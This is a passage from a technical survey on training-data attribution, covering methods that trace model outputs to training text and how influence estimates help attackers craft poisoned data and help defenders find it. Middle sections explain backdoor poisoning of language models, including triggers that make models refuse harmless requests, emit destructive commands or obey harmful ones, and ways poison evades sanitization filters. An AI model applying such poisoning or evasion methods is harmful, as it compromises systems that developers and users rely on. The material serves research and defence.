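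*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in tracing program code. Renaming variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. In preliminary tests on snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points below that of another method, HST. On snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, OLMoTrace did better.

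Some answers have few word-for-word matches in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found few matches in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so 1% may not be unusually low, but the matches still do little to explain the model's decisions.

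*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) relaxes the requirement for identical words by returning the phrases most similar to a query. Its tests used queries of at most ten tokens and included an English corpus of over a trillion tokens. A search like this should find a sentence with a few synonyms swapped in, but it would probably miss one reworded as thoroughly as the lighthouse paraphrase.

### Asking a second model to judge

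A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but having it read every training text for every query would take far too much computation. *FastTrack* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the reading by sorting and labelling the corpus once, before any query arrives. It groups texts with similar embeddings and keeps splitting the groups until none has more than 100 texts. GPT-4 then gives each group five to ten keywords.

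For each query, FastTrack picks the groups whose keywords are similar to it and passes their texts to GPT-4, 15 at a time. GPT-4 writes a short analysis and scores each text 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. FastTrack outputs a set of texts rather than a ranking, so it can return nothing, which is useful when no training text supports the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested FastTrack on 100 queries from FTRACE-TREX, with a fixed pool of 10,000 training sentences. They also used VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions in which one version of a passage supports a claim and another contradicts it. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The other methods produce rankings, so their scores use the best cut-off.

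| Method | FTRACE-TREX | VitaminC, 10,000 texts | VitaminC, 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.02 | – | – |
| Embeddings | 0.01 | 0.48 | – |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| FastTrack | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| FastTrack with a perfect judge | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

By the paper's own figures, FastTrack improves F1 by about 80% over BM25 on FTRACE-TREX and 65% on VitaminC. These gains are large but smaller than the paper's claim of more than 100% over the best existing methods. Rewording the queries lowered the precision of BM25's first result from 0.83 to 0.62 but left FastTrack's precision and recall unchanged.

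FastTrack was also 33 times faster than TracIn on the 100 FTRACE-TREX queries. But TracIn is a poor baseline here, because the test counted a sentence as correct wherever its gap was, and TracIn mostly missed sentences with a different gap from the query's. Akyürek and colleagues' scoring had avoided this problem. TrackStar's reusable index would probably also reduce FastTrack's speed advantage.

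FastTrack's errors come from both stages. If the correct sentences are a minority in their group, the keywords may not cover them, and they never reach GPT-4. GPT-4 also made mistakes. When asked whether Kerala had more than 20 confirmed COVID-19 cases by 14 March 2020, it accepted a text reporting 182 cases on 28 March. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the grouping is probably now the main limit on accuracy.

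The other limit is the number of requests the method needs. With at most 100 texts per group, the 365 million passages of C4 would need at least 3.65 million groups, each with its own request for keywords. Later work has used judging models more sparingly. Chang and colleagues used one to grade only the passages that other methods had retrieved, and Li and colleagues used their small trained scorer instead.

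FastTrack does not use the model under study, so it would return the same texts for any model that gave the same answer, including one that had never trained on them. Its results are evidence that a text in the corpus supports the answer, which is what a fact checker needs, but not that the model learned the answer from that text.

### Training the model to name its sources

A developer who controls training can try to teach the model to cite the sources of its facts. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each training document an identifier and continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the other half. The 100,000 documents were collections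 of short statements about fictitious people, and each fact appeared in only one document.

Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document hardly worked, because the model learned to connect it with the document as a whole rather than with individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of source was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Those identifiers contained parts of people's surnames. When they were random numbers instead, the figure was 39.8%. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Another version, which added less text, put the identifier once at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This worked reasonably well.

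Real documents proved much harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used document titles as identifiers for Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. When the titles were simply appended, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct for each of two sets of questions, one about the scientific papers and one about the fictional documents.

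The model had memorised many of the titles but could rarely name the right one as the source of its answer. In a test on the fictional documents, it named the right title 27% of the time when shown the full text, and 75% after more repetitions. When given a question and its own answer, it named the right title 8% of the time, and 6% after the extra repetitions.

Huang and colleagues therefore generated practice material in which the model answers questions about a named document and cites documents for reworded facts. This material added seven times as many tokens as the original corpus contained. The share of correct citations rose to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents. On Wikipedia questions it rose only from 24.1% to 30.9%. The model could already guess many Wikipedia titles, because the title is usually the name of the subject.

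Most citations were therefore still wrong. However, the scoring for papers and fictional documents counted only one document per question as correct, so it may have rejected others that also support the answer. A correct citation shows that the model links the answer to a document that supports it, but for Wikipedia, the model may have learned the fact from another page long before this training began.

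Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to name the dataset behind an answer, which is easier than naming the document. They give each dataset a provenance tag, a special token added to the vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms, once as usual and once with a debug marker before the prompt and the tag after the answer. When a developer puts the marker before a prompt, the model adds a tag after its answer. They designed the marker to work like a backdoor trigger, so ordinary users never see the tags.

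They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets: invented authors (TOFU), medical questions (ChatDoctor), unsafe requests (BeaverTails), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and hazardous knowledge (WMDP). For Llama-3-8B, the table gives the share of held-out questions for which each method identified the right dataset. ROUGE-L compares texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The classifier is a separate 1-billion-parameter language model.

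| Method | TOFU | ChatDoctor | BeaverTails | TruthfulQA | WMDP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 15.2% | 0% | 58.0% |
| Text embeddings | 99.5% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 61.0% | 100% | 90.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 96.6% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 100% | 94.4% |
| DebugLM | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Classifier | 99.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 92.1% | 100% | 98.0% |

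DebugLM's average is only 1.5 points above ROUGE-L's, which needs no special training, and the classifier beat both. The five datasets differ so much in subject and style that they are easy to tell apart. The test also counts a tag as correct if it names the dataset the question came from, which may not be the one the model learned its answer from. A model could therefore pass by sorting questions by topic. Removing a dataset and retraining would help show whether the tags identify the source of an answer or only its topic, but none of the experiments does this.

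Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM relies on more than surface features. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. DebugLM still usually named the right dataset, while the accuracy of the text-matching methods fell to near zero on TruthfulQA. But a single letter gives those methods nothing to match, while DebugLM can also use the question. In a harder test with a separate tag for each of 199 invented authors, DebugLM beat all the matching methods, though Mo and colleagues leave open whether tags would work for millions of overlapping sources.

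They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags. A tag is part of the model's output and needs checking like the rest of it.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Access needed | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Full corpus and the answer | These words occur in this training document |
| FastTrack | Corpus, the answer and a judging model | This training text supports the claim |
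| Document identifiers | Control of training | The model links its answer to this document |
| DebugLM | Control of training | The model links its answer to this dataset |
| Gradient methods | Corpus and weights | Training on this text would change the answer's probability |

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, contrast methods that add markers before training with methods that infer sources afterwards. They call attribution from markers deterministic and inferred attribution probabilistic. "Deterministic" doesn't fit a model that has to predict its own markers, as the low citation scores on real documents show. Adding markers to a finished model also requires further training.

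Outsiders can rarely use any of these methods on the leading commercial models. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that the major developers keep their data sources secret. Publishing only the weights doesn't help, because all these methods require access to the corpus or control of training. A developer could run OLMoTrace on its own corpus and show users the matching passages without releasing the rest, though this would expose any private or copyrighted text in those passages.

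When a model's training corpus and weights are both public, outsiders can do more than match text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to estimate which training documents shaped a model's answers to questions about people's beliefs, intentions and everyday moral choices.

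## How does influence help an attacker choose or craft poisoned data?

An attacker works in the opposite direction from fact tracing. They start from an output they want and can use influence estimates to look for training examples that would produce it.

### A problem with two levels

An attacker who poisons data never touches the model. They choose some data, the victim trains on it along with clean data, and the attack works only if the resulting model misbehaves. This gives an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

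$$\max_{D_p}\; L(z_q,\hat\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\,\in\, D_c\cup D_p} L(z,\theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poisoned data, and $z_q$ is the query the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would instead minimise the loss on that answer, and one who wants to reduce overall accuracy would replace $z_q$ with a whole test set.

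The inner problem takes the most computation because each candidate for $D_p$ needs its own training run. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who used retraining to measure how each number affects the query would need 3,072 runs just to plan one small change to one photograph.

Koh and Liang replace those runs with an influence estimate. Instead of asking what happens if a training example z gets more weight, they ask what happens if its input x changes slightly. The derivative of the query's loss is approximately

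$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence formula with the training example's gradient replaced by the rate at which that gradient changes as each pixel value changes. The result has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel would raise the query's loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it would.

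In the earlier example, fitting a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives 4. Suppose the query is 3 and the attacker can alter the last data point. The query's gradient is 4 − 3 = 1 and the Hessian is 1. The last point's gradient is 4 − x, which falls by 1 for each unit that x rises. The formula gives −1/4 × 1 × (−1) = 0.25 per unit, so raising the 10 to 10.4 should add 0.1 to the query's loss. Refitting moves the fit to 4.1 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.605, an increase of 0.105.

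### Flipping a prediction with one photograph

Koh and Liang tried this in 2017 on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, a large image network already trained, and retrained only its last layer on 900 photographs of each animal. The classifier got 591 of 600 test photographs right. For each of the 591, they tried to flip the prediction by altering as few training photographs as possible. They moved each pixel a small step in the direction given by the derivative, retrained the last layer, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

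Each attack targeted a single prediction. Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to flip the target in 335 of the 591 cases (57%). Altering two was enough in 77% of cases, and altering ten was enough in all but one. In a separate test, altering one training photograph flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's own dog. That photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier's confidence was lower on it than on any other training photograph. Examples that a model fits badly have more influence, so ambiguous photographs are good ones to alter.

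The setting made the attack easier than usual. Only the last layer was trained, so the loss had a single lowest point, as the influence formula assumes. The training set was also small, and Koh and Liang expect larger ones to be harder to attack.

The alterations were also too small to see, and saving the photographs as ordinary image files, which round pixel values to 256 levels, would erase them. A real attacker would need either larger changes or access to the data in a more precise format.

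In pixels, an altered photograph moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between a photograph and its class average, but in the network's last feature layer it moved by about the full typical distance. So a defender who looked for unusual features might have caught the change.

### Poison that passes the filters

Many defenders remove unusual examples before training, which is called data sanitization. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks on linear classifiers to get past five such filters and reduce overall accuracy. The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

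A tight cluster of poisoned points gets past filters that flag isolated points, because each point has the others as neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can have the same effect on the model as any more varied set of poisoned points.

Other filters measure how far a point is from the average of its class. A few clustered points hardly move that average, so clustering doesn't help against these filters. Koh and colleagues instead made the filter a constraint in the attacker's optimisation problem. After each step along the influence derivative, they moved the poisoned point to the nearest position the filter would accept.

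With 3% poisoned data, this attack raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to more than 20% against each of the five defences. A basic version without clustering and some other improvements never raised it above 10%. A model's vulnerability also depends heavily on the data. The error rate rose from 1% to 8% on the dog and fish data and hardly changed on handwritten 1s and 7s.

The influence attack was too slow for a larger set of film reviews, which had almost 90,000 word features. Koh and colleagues instead used attacks that work backwards from the model the attacker wants. The attacker first chooses parameters that do badly on the test set but fit the training data well, then looks for poison that leads training to those parameters. Like influence, this approach avoids the inner training run, but it was more practical. It raised the error rate on the reviews from 12% to 29%.

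All these results assume an attacker who knows the clean data, the test set and the victim's training procedure. Koh and colleagues made this assumption because they wanted to know how bad an attack could be. The figures are therefore a better measure of how weak the filters are than of what a typical attacker would achieve.

### Gradient matching

Attacks that rely on fixed features work much less well when the victim trains a deep network from scratch, because the features change during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, addressed this by matching gradients. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The attacker can make slight changes to real photographs of Labradors so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the otter photograph labelled "Labrador" would. Anyone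 checking the labels would notice a mislabelled otter, but the altered photographs are correctly labelled.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the otter with the wrong label, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on the i-th altered photograph with its correct label. The attack changes the photographs to minimise

$$1-\frac{g\cdot\sum_i g_i}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \sum_i g_i\rVert}$$

The fraction is a cosine similarity. Attribution methods look for examples where it is high, while the attack alters examples to make it high. As in TracIn, a training step that reduces the loss on the altered photographs then tends to reduce the attacker's loss too. Geiping and colleagues use the cosine because the length of gradients changes too much during training to match throughout.

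The attackers calculate the gradients on one finished model, trained on clean data. The victim's model starts from different random parameters, which then change throughout training, so the gradients aren't guaranteed to match on it. In practice they matched well enough for the attack to work on a ResNet-34, a standard image network, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The attack altered 0.1% of the training photographs and changed each pixel value by no more than about 8 out of 255.

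Gradient matching also takes far less computation than MetaPoison, the attack it replaced, which differentiated through a few steps of training at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, while gradient matching takes about as much as one pass, plus a trained model to start from. They also found that strong differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single example on the model, was the only existing defence that gave even partial protection.

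### Are influence estimates too fragile?

Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi argued in a 2021 paper that "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile." This problem is especially serious for attackers, because they follow an influence estimate for many steps and may end up where it is most wrong. Koh and Liang reduced this danger by retraining after every step, which is practical for one layer but not for a large network.

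Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoid the approximation in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Training is a long sequence of calculations, each of which has a derivative. They multiply these derivatives in reverse order, from the final loss back through every training step, to get the exact effect of a small change in any training example, which they call a metagradient. MAGIC uses the same idea for attribution.

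The backward calculation needs the model's state at every training step, and storing them all takes too much space. Engstrom and colleagues store a few and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training. If a run of 1,000 steps is divided into ten parts, and each part into ten again until only single steps remain, the method would need about 30 stored states at a time and about as much extra computation as three more runs.

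Metagradients of ordinary training runs were almost useless, and many were infinite. An exact derivative describes only tiny changes, and the outcome of ordinary training can jump around so much that the derivative doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. So besides changing the estimate, Engstrom and colleagues addressed the fragility objection by modifying the network and its training to make the outcome vary more smoothly, which slightly reduced accuracy.

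Engstrom and colleagues tested their metagradient method on attacks that reduce a deep network's overall accuracy, which had been very hard to do. The attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point from about 92%, while the metagradient attack reduced it to 78%. A real attacker can't make the victim use a smooth training procedure, so they also trained a standard network on the same poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

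The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using exact derivatives, because Gradient Cancelling doesn't use influence estimates. Like the later attacks of Koh and colleagues, it picks a bad model first and then looks for data that would produce it. Its developers had reported larger drops in accuracy, but they used pixel values outside the valid range, which Engstrom and colleagues didn't allow. The metagradient attack could also change labels, and its only constraint was that images and labels be valid. Whether it would get past filters or a human check is unknown.

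### Selecting poison for a language model

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so work on language models has looked more at which examples to poison. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied this choice for backdoors in fine-tuning. They varied only which examples carried the backdoor, keeping the trigger, the planted behaviour, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed.

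The main tests used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and three planted behaviours: refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to harmful requests. In the smaller version of these tests, the attacker selected two to five examples from a pool of 800 or 900. There are about 27 billion ways to choose four examples from a pool of 900, and the only sure way to judge a set is to fine-tune the model on it.

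An attacker can use attribution scores to avoid testing every possible set of examples. The attacker estimates how much each example would help the attack, adds up the scores in each set, and tests only the sets with the highest totals. Muhamed and colleagues compared this with their own method, SAILS, which trains a small language model on the results of several hundred real fine-tuning runs to predict how well a whole set will work. SAILS then tests the sets it predicts will work best and learns from the results. The table gives the share of new prompts containing the trigger on which the backdoor worked.

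| How the attacker chose the set | Sets tested | Refusal | Command | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of the random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| TRAK with hidden-state similarity | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| TRAK with hidden-state similarity | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

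SAILS was on average three times as successful as a typical random set. But an attacker who can do 1,500 fine-tuning runs could instead test 1,500 random sets and keep the best one, and SAILS beat that best set by 21 points. The paper's headline gain of 30 points over influence methods comes from a comparison in which those methods had only ten tests. With 1,500 tests each, SAILS's lead over the strongest influence method is also 21 points.

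Ranking sets by attribution scores (TRAK and hidden-state similarity) did no better on average than testing the same number of random sets and keeping the best one. The scores were mainly useful when the attacker could test only a few sets.

Muhamed and colleagues give two reasons adding up scores works poorly. The scores may be inaccurate, which is the fragility problem again, and more exact derivatives might fix that. But even perfect scores for single examples would miss how examples work together. In the refusal test, a set built by repeatedly adding the example that helped most had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best alone reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%.

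Selecting for higher scores could make an attack less successful. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 examples to 50,000. The sets they found had higher TRAK scores, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, the larger pool raised the success rate from 60% to 68%.

### Does an attacker need any of this?

An attacker who can add a few hundred documents may not need to choose them carefully. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. They didn't optimise the poisoned documents. The backdoor failed with 100 of them but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had over 20 times as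 much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught models to agree to harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If the number of poisoned examples matters this much, an attacker who can add more has little reason to run hundreds of trials to choose them. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had some effect, so they measured the benefit of selection where it was likely to be large.

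An attack with so few poisoned examples can also be fragile. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, the success rate of SAILS's sets fell to 0% in training that used all the data at every step. With ordinary training, which uses a small batch at each step, some runs still had success rates of up to 71%. A poisoned example probably has more effect in a small batch because fewer clean examples dilute it. Souly and colleagues similarly suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of training steps that include poison.

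The 250-document result is for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that usually follows pretraining. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

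Their poisoned documents also contained long stretches of random text, which a developer's quality filters might remove. An attacker who had to disguise the poison would face a constrained problem like the one Koh and colleagues solved for linear classifiers, and using gradients might then be worth the effort. Gradients are already worth using in clean-label attacks on images, because ordinary photographs of Labradors would not make a network mislabel an otter.

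Influence methods also require more access than most attackers have. They need the victim's weights or a similar model, while Souly and colleagues' attacker only needs to get documents into the training data. SAILS doesn't need the weights, but it needs hundreds of trial runs, which would be unaffordable for pretraining. However, a version of SAILS trained on small fine-tuning runs could choose sets for larger runs. Those sets worked 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% to 34% for the average random set. Sets chosen for one model carried over less reliably to others, beating random sets on six of nine other models in two of the three tests and on four in the third.

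Selection may be more useful to developers who test their own models. They have the weights, can do the trial runs, and want to know how much damage a given number of poisoned examples could do. In the refusal test, the set of four examples that SAILS found made the backdoor work 72% of the time. A random set of four typically made it work 4% of the time, so a developer who tried only one random set might have concluded that four examples were harmless.

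## Can a poisoned classifier's error be traced to the planted examples?

A defender usually starts from an error, such as an otherwise accurate classifier giving the wrong label to a photograph with a small red square in it. The obvious way to look for poisoned training data is to score every training example with an influence function, using the photograph and its wrong label as the query, and inspect the highest-ranked examples. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Of about 50,000 training images, 20 had the red square and the attacker's label. With 20 misclassified test images as a joint query, only 2 of the 20 poisoned images ranked in the top 190 by influence score.

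A poor approximation could explain this, so the researchers also measured the real effect of leaving images out by retraining the network 39 times, each time without one image. They left out the ten images with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and the remaining poisoned ones. Many of the poisoned images made hardly more difference than clean ones, so even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not have identified them.

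### Why one missing example makes no difference

A backdoor planted with 20 images usually still works with 19. In a similar test with 50 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues could delete a random half of the whole training set without weakening the attack. The attack took hold as the training set grew from about 10% to 50% of its full size, or from about 5 poisoned images to about 25. Within that range an extra poisoned image makes a difference, but on the full dataset it has almost no effect. Similarly, when forty web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them has little effect because the others remain.

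Their remedy is to measure an example's effect on many smaller training sets and average the results. They call this the average marginal effect:

$$\mathrm{AME}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\,\right]$$

Here S is a random subset of the other training examples, and U(S) is the probability that a model trained on S gives the attacker's label. S is drawn by picking a rate p at random from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then including each example with probability p.

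For example, suppose an attack works whenever at least two of three planted examples are present. Removing any one of them from the full training set leaves two, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. In a random subset, adding a planted example makes the difference when exactly one of the other two is there, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over the four rates, this is 0.4. A clean example gets 0. (If p could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average would be the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.)

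Like datamodels, the method trains a large number of models on random subsets of the data and fits one linear formula to all the results, because measuring each example separately would take far too many training runs. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to exactly zero, because only a few examples should matter for a poisoned prediction. In theory, the number of models needed grows with the number of poisoned examples and only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

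The varying rates were essential. When every subset contained half of the data, the method found only 3% of the 50 poisoned images, although that test also used fewer models. A random half of the data already contains enough poisoned images for the attack to succeed, so adding one more does not affect the outcome.

The regression still needs a cut-off between real effects and noise. Lin and colleagues give each training example a fake twin, a random column of data that had no part in the training. Any weight the regression gives to a fake must be due to chance. They keep an example only if its weight beats its twin's by a margin larger than any by which a fake beat a real example. This rule, an adaptation of a statistical method called knockoffs, favours precision over recall:

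| Training data | Poisoned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 10 of 4,960 images | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50 of 50,000 images | 97% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 20 of 49,970 images | 95% | 59% |
| Handwritten digits, false labels | 10 of 3,578 writers | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet, watermark | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 100% | 78% |
| Book reviews, trigger sentence | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviewers | 99% | 97% |

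Because the method starts from a particular error, it could also tell attacks apart. When three attackers each planted 20 images with the square in a different place, the method identified the images from the attacker responsible for the error with a precision of at least 96%. SCAn, a defence that looks for outliers, put nearly all the poisoned images into one group along with many clean ones.

The method's weakness is the amount of training it needs. For the 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the paper's formula gives about 12,500 models. Each took 108.5 seconds to train, so training them one after another would take about 16 days. Fine-tuning the finished model on each subset took only 7.9 seconds, and recall rose to 87% with about 18,700 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning did worse when only 20 images were poisoned. Models trained from scratch had found 59% of those images, but the same number of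 fine-tuned models found less than 1%, and reaching 65% took six times as many.

Identifying poisoned images with high precision doesn't guarantee that deleting them will stop the attack. Deleting 54% of the 50 poisoned images would leave 23, about as many as remained in the random halves on which the attack still worked.

### Poison that the model learns too easily

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give another reason why influence scores miss poison. Planted examples often share one simple feature, such as a patch in a corner, which the network learns quickly and confidently. Influence scores then rank these examples low because of saturation. In this case, the planted examples cause the saturation together by making one another easy to predict.

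In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros did so about half the time, as expected by chance. Tracing this behaviour should have been easy because the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. However, none of the standard methods consistently ranked them among the top five training examples, and influence functions gave their highest scores to frogs.

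The correction is to scale every gradient to length 1, the same change that reversed the ranking in the two-parameter example at the start. Applied to TracIn, it gives a sum of cosine similarities over the saved checkpoints, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta_i)\rVert}$$

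Scaling mainly promotes examples with small gradients here, whereas in the search of C4 it helped TrackStar mainly by demoting long passages with large gradients. On the task with the zeros, scaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25, depending on the method, and GAS did best.

A layerwise version scales each layer's gradient separately. Without this scaling, poison that worked mainly through the middle layers could go unnoticed in one network, where the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

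Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the correction on clean data. They chose test photographs that a network sometimes got wrong, deleted the training images that each method ranked highest, and retrained. At every deletion size, the average error rate rose at least as much with the scaled version of each method as with the original. This is better evidence of influence than recovering planted images alone.

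### Finding the target

The methods described so far need someone to notice the error first. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the pattern of scores to look for the targeted input as well as the planted examples. A few planted examples can change a prediction only if each has an unusually strong effect on it, whereas an ordinary prediction depends on many examples with weak effects.

For each input in a set the defender cares about, their procedure computes the GAS score of every training example. It standardises these scores by subtracting their median and dividing by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. The input's rating is its κ-th largest standardised score, where the defender chooses κ. For example, suppose κ is 10. If 10,000 standardised scores follow a standard normal distribution, the tenth largest will be about 3.1. If 50 planted examples all score above 6, the tenth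 largest will be above 6 too, and the input will stand out.

They tested this on four published attacks:

- a burst of white noise that makes a speech recogniser hear each spoken digit as the next one up
- three kinds of visual trigger on CIFAR-10 images, the smallest a change to a single pixel
- 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 film-review snippets, aimed at one phrase, with a language model of 125 million parameters as the classifier
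- 50 clean-label images among 25,000, aimed at one photograph

The procedure identified the targets almost perfectly for the first three. For the clean-label images, the target's average rank was better than 1.25.

The choice of κ limits what the defender can find, since an attack with fewer than κ planted examples is hard to detect. An attacker who controls a tenth of the data would also be hard to catch, because the planted examples would no longer be unusual.

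### Deleting until the error goes away

A data-cleaning defence has to delete enough training data to stop the attack, but deleting too much makes the model worse at its ordinary work. Hammoudeh and Lowd use a known target to decide when to stop. They delete every training example whose standardised score for the target exceeds a cut-off, retrain, recompute the scores, and repeat until the model no longer gives the target the attacker's label. The table shows the results with GAS.

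| Attack | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted | Attack success before | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, white noise | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Images, visual trigger | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Text, one phrase | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Images, clean-label | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

Afterwards the attack failed on every target used, but only because the loop runs until it does. The effect on other inputs with the same trigger is a better test. The speech attack's success rate on all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the visual triggers' rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9% (6.7% with the layerwise version). So one known victim was enough to disable most of a backdoor, with almost no loss of accuracy.

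The rule can fail badly if the defender picks an input that nobody attacked. If the model's answer was already right, the loop deletes good data until the answer becomes wrong. An attacker could plant examples to cause this. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the loop may delete before a person checks.

They also tested attackers who know the defence. One chose to alter images that were expected to have low GAS influence scores. Even when this attacker knew the network's starting parameters, which a real attacker wouldn't, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by only 7%, to 0.93. A stronger attacker changed the clean-label attack to minimise an estimate of the GAS score while still trying to get the target misclassified. The area fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank worsened from 1.16 to 1.28.

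This evasion seems to have barely lowered the attack's success rate. The extra calculation took so much memory that the researchers had to shrink the attack, which alone cut its success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. With the evasion added, the reported rates average 63%. The defence held up because the attacker gained so little from the evasion. An attacker with more memory might gain more, since these tests were limited to four stand-in models for estimating the score.

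### Discarding the innocent data

Another way around the leave-one-out problem is to remove examples in large groups. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from a successful attack and traces its cause by repeatedly clustering the training data and pruning the clean clusters until only the suspected poison is left. Removing a cluster of clean images leaves the error in place, but removing one that contains most of the poison should eliminate it, even if removing any single poisoned image would not.

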